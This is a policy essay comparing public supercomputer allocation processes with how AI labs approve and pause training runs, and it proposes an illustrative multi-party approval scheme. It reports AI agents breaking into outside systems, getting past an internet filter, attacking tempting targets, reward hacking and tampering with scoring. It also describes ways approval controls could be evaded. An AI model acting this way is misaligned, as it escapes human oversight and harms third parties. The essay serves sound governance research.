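In all four cases, the public bodies seem to have left the model's risks to its developers. This may have been reasonable. BLOOM was less capable than the best commercial models of its time, and its developers wanted outsiders to examine it, so a reviewer in 2021 could fairly have concluded that the main risk was wasting the computing time.

This reasoning weakens as models improve. It also depends on the public models staying behind the commercial ones, which an allocation committee cannot guarantee. EuroHPC's largest awards already offer over four times as many GPU-hours as BLOOM's final run used, on newer chips, to companies that may have no independent ethics group. Adding a question about dangerous capabilities to the evaluation would take reviewers little time for most projects, and it would matter most for the few that work on biology, cyber security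 or very large general models.

### What these routes gave up for speed

Comparing proposals with each other was the easiest part of review to drop. PRACE's ordinary competition took five months, while EuroHPC's call, which judges proposals against a pass mark, promises access within one, even though both rely on outside experts and technical specialists. The calls covered different projects and machines, and EuroHPC's one month is a promise rather than a measured time, but much of the saving probably comes from not ranking every project against the others. The drawback is that good proposals can lose out by arriving late.

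Smaller awards also allow quicker decisions, as in ACCESS's lower tiers. Fast Lane limits the size of awards, and PRACE's emergency awards were small compared with its usual ones. PSC supported 12 COVID-19 projects with 18 million processor-hours, an average of 1.5 million each, while the XSEDE projects in Boudou and McKeon's study received an average of 35.7 million. Some of the COVID-19 teams may also have used other centres, so the real difference is probably smaller.

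The effect of a shallower review is the hardest to judge. A two-page proposal gives reviewers little to examine, and some of PRACE's proposals had no outside reviewer. No one seems to have compared the results of projects approved in days with those of similar projects approved in months, so there is little evidence that the longer reviews chose better science. Most applicants through the emergency routes were also established scientists doing familiar kinds of work with familiar codes, which was a safeguard in itself.

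A lab that needs a second opinion on a large training run can skip the ranking, but it cannot keep the award small, because the rule exists for large runs. It should use the time saved for a deeper review, by people who have a day or a week to study one run and the capabilities it is likely to produce. The Consortium's daily meetings show that a committee can be quick when its members treat the work as urgent. But its reviewers were judging whether a project was useful, and few had to consider whether it should happen at all.

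## How AI organisations decide on large compute jobs today

Public programmes have approved training runs of a million GPU-hours or more, but AI companies' biggest runs are much larger. OpenAI says it trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on more than 100,000 GPUs (Axios, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). The entire Frontier supercomputer has about 37,600. A run on 100,000 GPUs would use as many GPU-hours in 11 hours as BLOOM's whole final run, although the chips are different.

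Outsiders know far less about who approves a large run at an AI company than about who approves an INCITE project. INCITE is publicly funded and publishes its reviewers' questions. AI companies have no duty to publish such details, so the evidence comes from their safety policies, their own accounts of incidents and a few reports citing anonymous staff.

### Who divides the chips

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) is the most detailed of these reports and covers OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. Kahn reported that research teams had a computing budget, which the company reassessed every quarter. Between the quarterly meetings, researchers could request "flex" compute, or extra GPUs for new projects. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told one team that its requests had been refused, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions.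 All of this concerned budget and priority, and OpenAI may divide its chips differently now.

Anthropic, Google and Meta do not seem to have published any rules on which teams get chips, who decides, or how a team can challenge a refusal, so it is unclear whether the people who allocate chips at these companies can also stop a run for safety reasons.

The companies are more open about safety decisions. Under OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of the company's own leaders recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. If a model reaches the framework's highest level, Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

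*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison of company policies, lists the equivalent bodies elsewhere. At Google, one or more of three internal councils would approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. Anthropic would take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its current procedure may differ.

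These bodies base their decisions on what a model can do, so they have little evidence until somebody has trained and tested one. They can stop a run partway through or hold back a finished model. Research managers seem to decide whether to start a new run, and the companies describe that decision less than any other part of the process.

### OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike. In *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to this work.

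OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both leaders had resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20 percent. They said it had drawn on the ordinary quarterly budget, and managers had routinely rejected its flex requests. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Another said the team had been short of chips from the start. All the sources were anonymous, and nobody has published figures for the team's compute use.

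OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but it answered a group of US senators that summer. The Office of Senator Brian Schatz's *Letter to OpenAI* asked what steps the company was taking to devote 20 percent of its computing to safety research or, if it was not, what the actual percentage was. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would keep its promise over several years and that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says 'Dedicated' to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Altman repeated this in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*.

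The original wording partly supports OpenAI's position, because the company wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI also called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet", so the team could reasonably have expected a large share of the compute.

The timetable was just as vague. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it would get 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Suppose, as an invented example, that OpenAI had secured 100 million GPU-hours by July 2023. The team's first-year share could have been 20 million, 5 million or 1 million. If it had received 800,000 by May 2024, it would have been far behind under the first two schedules but almost on track under the third. Under the third, nobody could have shown before 2027 that OpenAI had broken its promise.

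The pledge also covers only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company adds more. If the total had grown tenfold by 2027, a fifth of the old amount would be 2 percent of the new one. In his 2024 post, Altman referred to "at least 20% of the computing resources" without that limit, which makes the promise sound much larger.

A project account at Oak Ridge has an opening balance and an end date, which would have settled how much compute the Superalignment team could use and for how long. OpenAI publicly promised the team compute but gave it no such account. The team's share depended on executives who also needed chips for other work, and on Sutskever, who, according to Kahn's sources, was the only member with enough influence to argue for more.

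The refusals were a form of rationing, and none of the sources suggested that managers thought the research was dangerous. The refusals still matter for safety approvals because reviewers of a training run need chips to test the model. If they have to request those chips from the managers who want the run to go ahead, a tight budget can weaken the review without anyone overruling the reviewers.

OpenAI has since tied some of its safety compute directly to the work that creates the risk. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring OpenAI's advanced models takes about 20 percent as much compute as the activity being monitored. The similarity to the 2023 figure is a coincidence, and the new figure covers a much narrower type of work. But OpenAI requires the monitoring for these jobs, so a manager cannot free up chips by refusing a request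 for it.

### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training for safety reasons. Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning (RL), the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Each task takes place in an environment, which combines a setting, such as a simulated computer, with a method of scoring the result. Models often have tools in these environments that let them run code and sometimes reach the internet.

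OpenAI's pauses followed an incident in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then searched its own records. On 30 July it reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computers, because a misconfiguration had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet.

The table shows what each company stopped and what it required before work could resume. It draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development* post, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

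| Company and period | What stopped | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, from April | All changes to its main RL environments, for about a month | Every repaired environment had to pass a new review |
| OpenAI, from July | Jobs in research clusters where advanced models could run code or use tools with internet access | Staff checked each type of work individually against new security controls |
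| OpenAI, two weeks in summer | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Safer environments and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned RL run | Evidence from smaller runs, and new safety and security requirements in place |
| Anthropic, several weeks in August | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | An automatic detector for attempts to escape, with manual review for some environments |

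#### OpenAI's decisions

OpenAI does not name who ordered or ended these pauses, and its posts only use "we". Its leaders probably approved them, because under its framework leadership decides on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group. But readers cannot tell whether anyone who wanted the run to continue also had a vote on stopping it.

The framework affected one decision. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Before its tests were complete, it paused every internal activity involving the model that did not yet meet its stricter security controls. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September.

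OpenAI was vaguer about the evidence it needed before restarting the largest run. It planned to use smaller runs to check how the models behaved and whether the safeguards worked, but it did not publish what results would be good enough. In one evaluation, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard hacking tasks and placed a tempting target in the surrounding systems, to see whether they would attack it instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to do so in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. A lab could decide before such an evaluation what result would keep a run on hold.

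The new requirements did not prevent another incident. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run had restarted, an agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, the Press Trust of India reported. This may have been a different run. OpenAI stopped it and then, for its most capable models, paused all other training, testing and use that involved tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company will again judge its own evidence.

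Also in September, OpenAI published a post titled *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as nuclear power have long relied on them. Before a training run, a team would have to set out its reasons for thinking the run was safe enough. Reviewers could then reject a specific claim, such as that the model cannot reach the internet, and check afterwards which claim had been wrong. The safety case would be only as reliable as its reviewers, and they might all work for the company that wrote it.

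OpenAI's rule for alerts during a run is much more precise. Automated monitors look for signs of problems such as data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. If the monitors find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under these targets, a run could continue for up to an hour after detection.

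Staff do not have to prove that something has gone wrong before stopping, so an uncertain or divided team should stop, just as a worried one would. However, OpenAI describes the pause as something it expects staff on duty to do, not something the system does automatically.

#### Anthropic's decisions

Anthropic's clearest approval rule applies to the environments that go into a run. By spring 2026, the company was creating them faster than it could check them. Some had scoring that a model could cheat (known as reward hacking), and others were broken. In April, Anthropic froze all changes, rewrote its standards and asked the owner of each environment to test and repair it. It flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after repairs.

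This means Anthropic checks some of the ingredients of a run separately from the run itself. One approved environment can go into many runs, much as one INCITE award covers many jobs. One of Anthropic's experiments suggests that checking environments also addresses the source of danger more directly than limiting chips. Researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave to the same degree. The danger came from the choice of environments, which a job scheduler would not have checked.

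The review also sometimes failed because a person dismissed a correct automated warning as a false positive, leaving the faulty environment in training. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing warnings. It could also require a second person to approve each dismissal.

An earlier case shows that a company can stop a training run without losing all of it. In February, Anthropic noticed that its Mythos Preview model was writing notes to an imaginary reviewer during RL training, apparently because this had earned it rewards elsewhere. The company discarded three days of training and continued from a saved version that had not learned the habit. Such a step is easier to order when the loss is this small. The team would have lost far more training if it had checked the model only at the end.

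Anthropic does not identify the person or committee that ordered its pauses either. It says it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to normal work. Most teams had met the conditions by early summer, but Anthropic has not published them.

### Whether outsiders can check

Neither company describes an outsider confirming, before training resumed, that its conditions had been met. The main independent check so far has been on the incidents themselves. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, published a review of OpenAI's July incident, while Anthropic was still planning a METR review of its incidents at the end of August, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Such reviews can show what went wrong, but not whether the company was right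 to restart.

Anthropic distinguishes between one company slowing down and the whole industry slowing down, and it accepts that an industry-wide slowdown must be verifiable. On 12 September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that people from outside organisations work inside AI companies as embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported.

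An evaluator embedded in the company could see a run before it starts, whereas METR began work only after the July incident. How much embedded evaluators achieve will depend on what they can see and whom they can tell. If they could compare the scheduler's records with the list of approvals, they could notice a run that nobody had approved. They would learn little about which runs the company had approved from the finished model alone.

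A second promise came on 29 September, when President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it.

An auditor could test whether a company follows its own approval rules, but this is useful only if the company has written them down. The board committee would probably add less at OpenAI, which already has one for safety and security. A company could also withdraw or dismiss its auditor without breaking the law. NSF's inspector general, who investigated the bitcoin miner, is in a stronger position because the inspector general reports to Congress.

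### A cluster that approves long jobs one at a time

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, runs a much smaller system and lends computing time on it to outside researchers who work on the safety of machine learning. Like the national centres, CAIS approves projects, but it also limits the length of individual jobs. Under its published policy, as of November 2025, Slurm stops every job after 48 hours. Researchers who need longer must message the staff, who decide case by case.

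The PI of a project can add up to four collaborators and needs permission for more. Access lasts until one of three yearly reviews, held in February, June and October, just after major conference deadlines. PIs must then report on their research to keep their access. Projects have no fixed limit on GPUs or GPU-hours, although Slurm gives lower priority to jobs that need many GPUs.

CAIS also restricts which research it permits on its cluster. It excludes work that improves the general abilities of AI systems, even if those improvements also make the systems safer. Researchers who use the cluster for anything outside their approved project face temporary or permanent suspension. Like the national centres, CAIS depends on people to notice such misuse.

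The 48-hour limit probably exists to stop long jobs from keeping other users waiting. It would have gaps as a safety control. A job on 8 GPUs for 100 hours uses 800 GPU-hours and needs approval, but a job on 64 GPUs for 40 hours uses 2,560 and does not. A researcher could also save a half-trained model after 47 hours and continue training it in a second job. On the 100,000 GPUs that OpenAI used for Astra, a 48-hour job would use 4.8 million GPU-hours without needing approval.

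The 48-hour limit also prevents a forgotten or unnoticed job from running for weeks, because the job stops unless somebody has agreed to let it continue. Only people with unusually long jobs have extra work to do, and messaging staff takes much less effort than writing a proposal. However, CAIS does not require a second person to agree to an extension, so one member of staff could apparently approve it alone.

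## What would and would not carry over to a frontier AI lab

In the table below, a limit is soft if a project can keep running jobs after using up its allocated time, and hard if the system prevents this.

| Case | What the approval covers | Who decides | Time to a decision | Limit | Checks during the work | Way round a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INCITE | A project, for one to three years | Centre managers, from a ranking by outside scientists | About five months | Soft | Regular reports and a yearly renewal | ALCC, or the centre director's share |
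| ACCESS | A project, for as long as its grant | Staff or a review committee, then the machine's operator | Two weeks for small requests, up to two months for the largest | Hard cap on credits | Progress report before the second half of the credits | A smaller tier, or another operator |
| DiRAC | A project, with time paid out by the quarter | A panel of scientists | Three to four months | Unused time expires each quarter | Usage check each quarter | A Seedcorn award, or the next round |
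| COVID-19 Consortium | A project | Scientists from many organisations, then the owners of the machines | One day at its fastest | No shared accounting | No shared record of use | The ordinary programmes |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | EuroHPC, in order of arrival | Four working days | Fixed amount, for three months | Final report | The other access modes |
| CAIS cluster | A project, and each job over 48 hours | CAIS staff | Case by case | Hard, at 48 hours | A review three times a year | Two shorter jobs in place of one |
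| OpenAI | Safeguards, and restarts after a pause | Leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group | Not published | Staff can stop a run | Automated monitors | Leadership can reject the advice |

A lab would need several people to decide on a specific run before it starts, and a scheduler that rejects the run without their agreement. None of the seven has both, but several have parts that a lab could use.

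### Features that transfer

ACCESS asks for more evidence for larger requests. This practice would transfer well to a frontier lab, because the size of a training run is one of the few things anyone knows about it in advance. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law article, recommends using training compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because it is only a rough guide to danger.

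A filter based on size alone would miss some dangerous models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 needed, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Because such models might help someone design a biological weapon, a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set their reporting threshold a thousand times lower than the one for other models. A lab's application form should therefore require applicants to state the model's purpose and training data. If either involves biology or hacking, even a tiny run should go to the strictest reviewers.

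INCITE judges scientific merit separately from technical readiness. This would also work in a lab, with a separate safety judgement added. Research managers would decide whether the company wants the run, engineers would decide whether it will work, and safety reviewers would decide whether it should go ahead on safety grounds. The safety reviewers could then refuse a run without arguing about the science, much as Oak Ridge's export-control office can.

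A lab could adopt a narrower version of ACCESS's conflict rules, barring anyone from reviewing a request if they share a manager with the applicant, have worked on the model in the past year, or would earn a bonus from its release.

OpenAI already has a process similar to ACCESS's release of credits in two halves. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs one safety review before it moves from sandboxed research to employee use, and another before its public release. These reviews come between training and use, so a lab would also need reviews during the training run. OpenAI's decision in August to train smaller models before its largest one resembles Marsh's preliminary allocation at Oak Ridge.

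Each run also needs a named person responsible for it, like a PI. INCITE publishes the PI's name with the title and size of every award. Doing this before a release would show competitors a lab's plans, but the lab could give an auditor the full list and publish the totals, including how many runs the reviewers refused. The companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

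### Features that do not transfer

An annual deadline would be far too slow for AI development. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI had tested and rejected a successor to GPT-6 Astra within a month of Astra's release. Approvers who met each June to decide on runs starting the following February would be relying on tests of outdated models. Approval by project-year has the same weakness, and it also covers jobs that no reviewer has seen. It would suit small experiments but not large runs.

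Soft limits keep a public supercomputer busy, but a safety limit has to stop the work quickly. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI has built a system called Control Room, which can halt further output from the models in its research jobs within 35 seconds of a stop order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team has not built its own off switch.

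INCITE used 108 outside reviewers for one round, some of them from companies. A lab could not show the plans for its next model to that many people, especially if some worked for competitors. It would need a few paid reviewers under contract. Amodei now wants embedded evaluators to have "employee-like access", according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

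The approval criteria would carry over least well. INCITE gives the most weight to potential impact, so a brilliant but dangerous proposal would probably rank near the top. AI companies' safety policies start with risk instead. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes commitments to halt development if a worrying capability emerges before safeguards are ready. Approvers could apply the same idea by asking the team, before a run, which capabilities it expects, which test results would reveal them, and what it would do then.

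The team could answer with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents as one option for developers. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want the run, just as INCITE expects a PI to show that the code works at scale. But the method is immature. OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (The Indian Express).

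### How the amounts of computing compare

INCITE's usual maximum on Frontier is 2 million node-hours per project, or 8 million GPU-hours. AMD, which makes the GPUs, rates each at 383 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, a less precise kind that is common in AI training. Each node has four GPUs, so its peak is about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. Training never reaches that peak. At 30 percent of it, a plausible rate on a large machine, one node-hour provides about 1.65 × 10¹⁸ operations, and 2 million provide about 3 × 10²⁴.

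| Amount of computing | Operations |
|---|---|
| US reporting threshold for biological models, 2023 (revoked) | 10²³ |
| INCITE's usual maximum award on Frontier | 3 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4, as cited by Belfield | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| All INCITE awards on Frontier for 2025 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| US reporting threshold for other models, 2023 (revoked) | 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI | 5 × 10²⁶ |

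xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about eight times as much computing as INCITE awarded on Frontier for all of 2025, when 55 projects shared the machine. If Frontier ran at 40 percent of its peak, the ratio would still be about six. Flagship models have probably grown since.

The lower threshold equals about 60,000 node-hours on Frontier, less than a tenth of the median INCITE award there. An allocation committee that focused on its largest awards would miss models of that size.

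Suppose a lab has 100,000 GPUs, each with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 chip. At 30 percent of the peak, each GPU-hour provides about 10¹⁸ operations. The lab could supply all of INCITE's 2025 time on Frontier in less than four weeks. It would make far fewer decisions than INCITE for the same amount of computing, so it could spend much longer on each one.

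### An illustrative scheme for 100,000 GPUs

Other proposals for shared approval go further than anything labs have described. Sastry and colleagues suggest dividing control of the "start switch" for risky training runs among several parties, who would cast digital votes or vetoes. The chips would process a job only if every party had signed it cryptographically. They compare this to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one authorised person to open, but call their idea speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme cases. Belfield proposes that companies first submit risk assessments to the government and eventually need a regulator's approval before a frontier run, as they do before a rocket launch.

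*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes that an internal team report to an independent oversight board, which would make the final decisions. The paper is about the use of models inside a company, not their training, but the same structure would suit both.

The scheme below borrows the signatures and the independent board and needs no new law. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are guesses that no lab has tested.

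| | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours, counted over the model's whole history | Up to 100,000 | 100,000 to 5 million | Over 5 million |
| Approvers | Team leader, then an automatic check | Two reviewers from outside the team's management line | Four of a panel of five, including its safety and security members |
| Time to a decision | Minutes | Two working days | Ten working days |
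| Expiry if the run has not started | End of the quarter | 30 days | 60 days |
| Release of chip time | All at once | All at once | A quarter at a time, with tests before each new release |

The small tier ends at about 10²³ operations, and the large tier starts a little above INCITE's usual maximum award. Large requests go to a panel, as do small requests that raise a question about biology, hacking or access to the internet. The panel has a safety specialist, a security specialist, a computing engineer, a research leader from another team and one person from outside the company.

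Each approval lists the run's owner, the planned size of the model, the data and the training environments. The scheduler rejects any medium or large job without the required signatures. A team can appeal against a refusal to an independent committee of the company's board, but it cannot take the same run to other approvers.

In an emergency, such as an attack on a model that customers are using, two on-call approvers can start a run of up to 1 million GPU-hours, as long as one is a safety specialist. The scheduler stops the run after 72 hours unless the panel has confirmed it. Any on-call approver can stop a run alone at any time.

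The lab has about 73 million GPU-hours a month. Suppose it approves one large run of 36 million, 30 medium runs averaging 1 million each, and 300 small runs that share the remaining 7 million or so. The reviewers would then have the following work.

| Task | Number per month | People | Hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New large run | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Later releases for large runs | 3 | 5 | 4 | 60 |
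| Medium runs | 30 | 2 | 3 | 180 |
| Small runs sent to the panel | 5 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Spot checks on other small runs | 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Daily comparison of running jobs with approvals | 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Total | | | | 500 |

That is about three full-time jobs. If an hour of a reviewer's time costs $300 and a GPU-hour costs $2, the reviews cost $150,000 a month and the computing costs $146 million. But if half the cluster stood idle for one day while a team waited for a decision, the lab would lose $2.4 million, the cost of 16 months of reviews. Teams should therefore apply while they are still preparing their data, and the lab should run other jobs on the chips in the meantime.

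The size limits would need regular revision. According to research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, better algorithms have halved the compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability about every nine months. At that rate, 5 million GPU-hours in September 2027 would achieve what takes 10 million in December 2026. Limits meant to catch a certain level of ability should therefore fall, but limits meant to catch only the leading models should rise, because the largest runs keep growing. The lab would have to decide which purpose matters more, and safety is a reason to base the limits on ability.

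### Testing the scheme

#### A run split into small jobs

Suppose a team wants to train a model with 12 million GPU-hours and splits the run into 150 jobs of 80,000 each to avoid the panel. Each job continues from the model saved by the previous one. The scheduler adds up the GPU-hours from all the jobs that trained the model, so the second job brings the total to 160,000 and needs two reviewers, who would ask how large the model will become. If the reviewers missed the plan, the 63rd job would bring the total above 5 million and go to the panel.

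The EU's AI Act also counts cumulatively, including the compute used for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and for generating training data. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that proposes legal limits on AI, would add a larger model's training compute to the total for a distilled model (a smaller model that learns from the larger one's output), but would leave out the compute used for discarded trial models.

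Under cumulative counting, every slight adjustment to a model that has passed 5 million GPU-hours would count as a large run. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, dealt with this by treating a fine-tuned model as new only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. In the illustrative scheme, the panel could state how much further training its approval covers, and adjustments within that amount would go through the small tier.

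That would leave a gap, because a little fine-tuning can do a lot of harm. Sastry and colleagues cite researchers who removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat model with one GPU and $200. No size limit would catch a run that small, so the lab would have to rely on the questions about purpose, the spot checks and tight control over who can copy the model.

#### An executive who overrules the board

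Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, executives can reject the safety advisers' recommendations. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, an essay on an earlier version of this policy, welcomed the board's explicit power to override executives but worried that the structure had no veto points. It also asked how the company could be sure that the directors would know about a decision in time to reverse it and feel able to do so.

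In the illustrative scheme, the chief executive cannot sign approvals, so the scheduler would block a refused run even if the chief executive ordered it to start. The chief executive could still replace the safety specialist with someone more agreeable, or instruct the administrators to bypass the check. To guard against this, the lab could require the board committee's consent to remove a panel member, and could report every attempted override to the external auditor within a day.

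Neither rule would stop an executive who had the directors' support or could replace them. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, but he soon returned. Against someone that powerful, the scheme mainly ensures that several people know about the run and that a record of the refusal exists outside the company. Stopping the run would take a regulator with legal powers.

#### An administrator who changes the limits

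An administrator can raise a project's limits in Slurm in a few seconds. Requiring signed approvals makes this less useful, because the administrator does not hold the approvers' keys. But the administrator may be able to replace the software that checks the signatures. Sastry and colleagues would put the check in the chips, though they warn that the mechanisms are unproven and could create new security risks.

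Until then, the lab has to rely on detecting secret runs. OpenAI has recommended write-once storage for the records of what its AI agents do, so that nobody can edit them later, and a lab could store its scheduler's log in the same way. Belfield describes a direct check on the chips, in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen ones. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work. With both measures in place, an administrator who started a secret run would have to get around both the log and the chip checks to hide it.

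#### AI agents that submit jobs

AI agents can also submit jobs, much faster than people can. If an engineer has 40 agents and each starts a separate model with 5,000 GPU-hours a day, each job is small but the total is 200,000 GPU-hours a day. The scheme as described would let them all run without review, since it counts compute per model. It would also need to count the total compute used by each person and all of their agents. With a monthly limit of 100,000 GPU-hours per person, the 21st job on the first day would need a reviewer.

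Agents should never be able to approve anything. After the September escape at OpenAI, a lab should expect a capable agent to find flaws in its approval system as well. Approvers could keep their keys on physical devices that an agent cannot pick up, like the tokens at Oak Ridge. OpenAI says it now has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, and a lab could have its own strongest models try to start an unapproved job.

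Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Under the scheme, the lab could use that period to decide which jobs the new model may submit.

### Objections

Many people at AI companies would object that a rival could use the delay to get ahead. OpenAI's tighter security has caused "significant costs and delays to frontier research", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

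Ten working days is short compared with the delays the companies have already accepted. Ortutay reports that in November 2026 Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no particular incident had prompted it. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape, about as long as the panel would take to review a run. If the panel prevented one such halt, it would make up for much of the delay it caused.

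But Anthropic may have been able to take six weeks because it was ahead. thezvi argued in September that its lead would let it hold back some models for a while, and a lab in third place would face more pressure to skip the review. OpenAI proposes common standards that would let developers be cautious without losing ground, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body by early 2027. Until such standards exist, a company that reviews its runs carefully can lose ground to competitors that don't.

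Leaks are a problem because approvers need to know something about a run to judge it, and only a few employees may know the details. Sastry and colleagues recommend carefully limiting what approvers see. The outside member of the panel could receive the test results, the safety case and the total compute, but not the model's design. However, an approver who can't see the design may miss a danger in it. Sastry and colleagues also suggest research into cryptographic proofs that could confirm a claim about a run without revealing anything else.

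Rubber-stamping may be the most likely failure. A reviewer who has seen 200 harmless medium runs will probably read the next one less carefully, and INCITE's approval of every renewal in one round might reflect the same habit. A lab could measure this by occasionally sending its reviewers a fake request with a serious flaw. If they approved two out of five, the lab would know its reviews were failing before a real run exposed the problem. Checking small runs automatically also helps, because reviewers then see about 30 medium runs a month instead of hundreds of requests.

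The approvers may also come to share the interests of the people they review. Most of the panel would be employees, and many employees own shares. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, so refusing a training run could now reduce the value of the reviewers' own savings. It would help to pay panel members in cash, give them fixed terms and have the board committee appoint the outsider. But the directors also own shares or answer to people who do.

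A government body does not have that conflict, which is the best argument for Amodei's proposal that the law should block the training of models whose capabilities have outgrown their safeguards. But Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may try to capture a regulator, and that anyone with a veto gains great power and can block useful work, including work on safety. Limiting the veto to the largest runs would reduce the harm, because smaller experiments could go ahead without the government's involvement. Requiring written reasons for each refusal would also help, because a company could then challenge a bad one.
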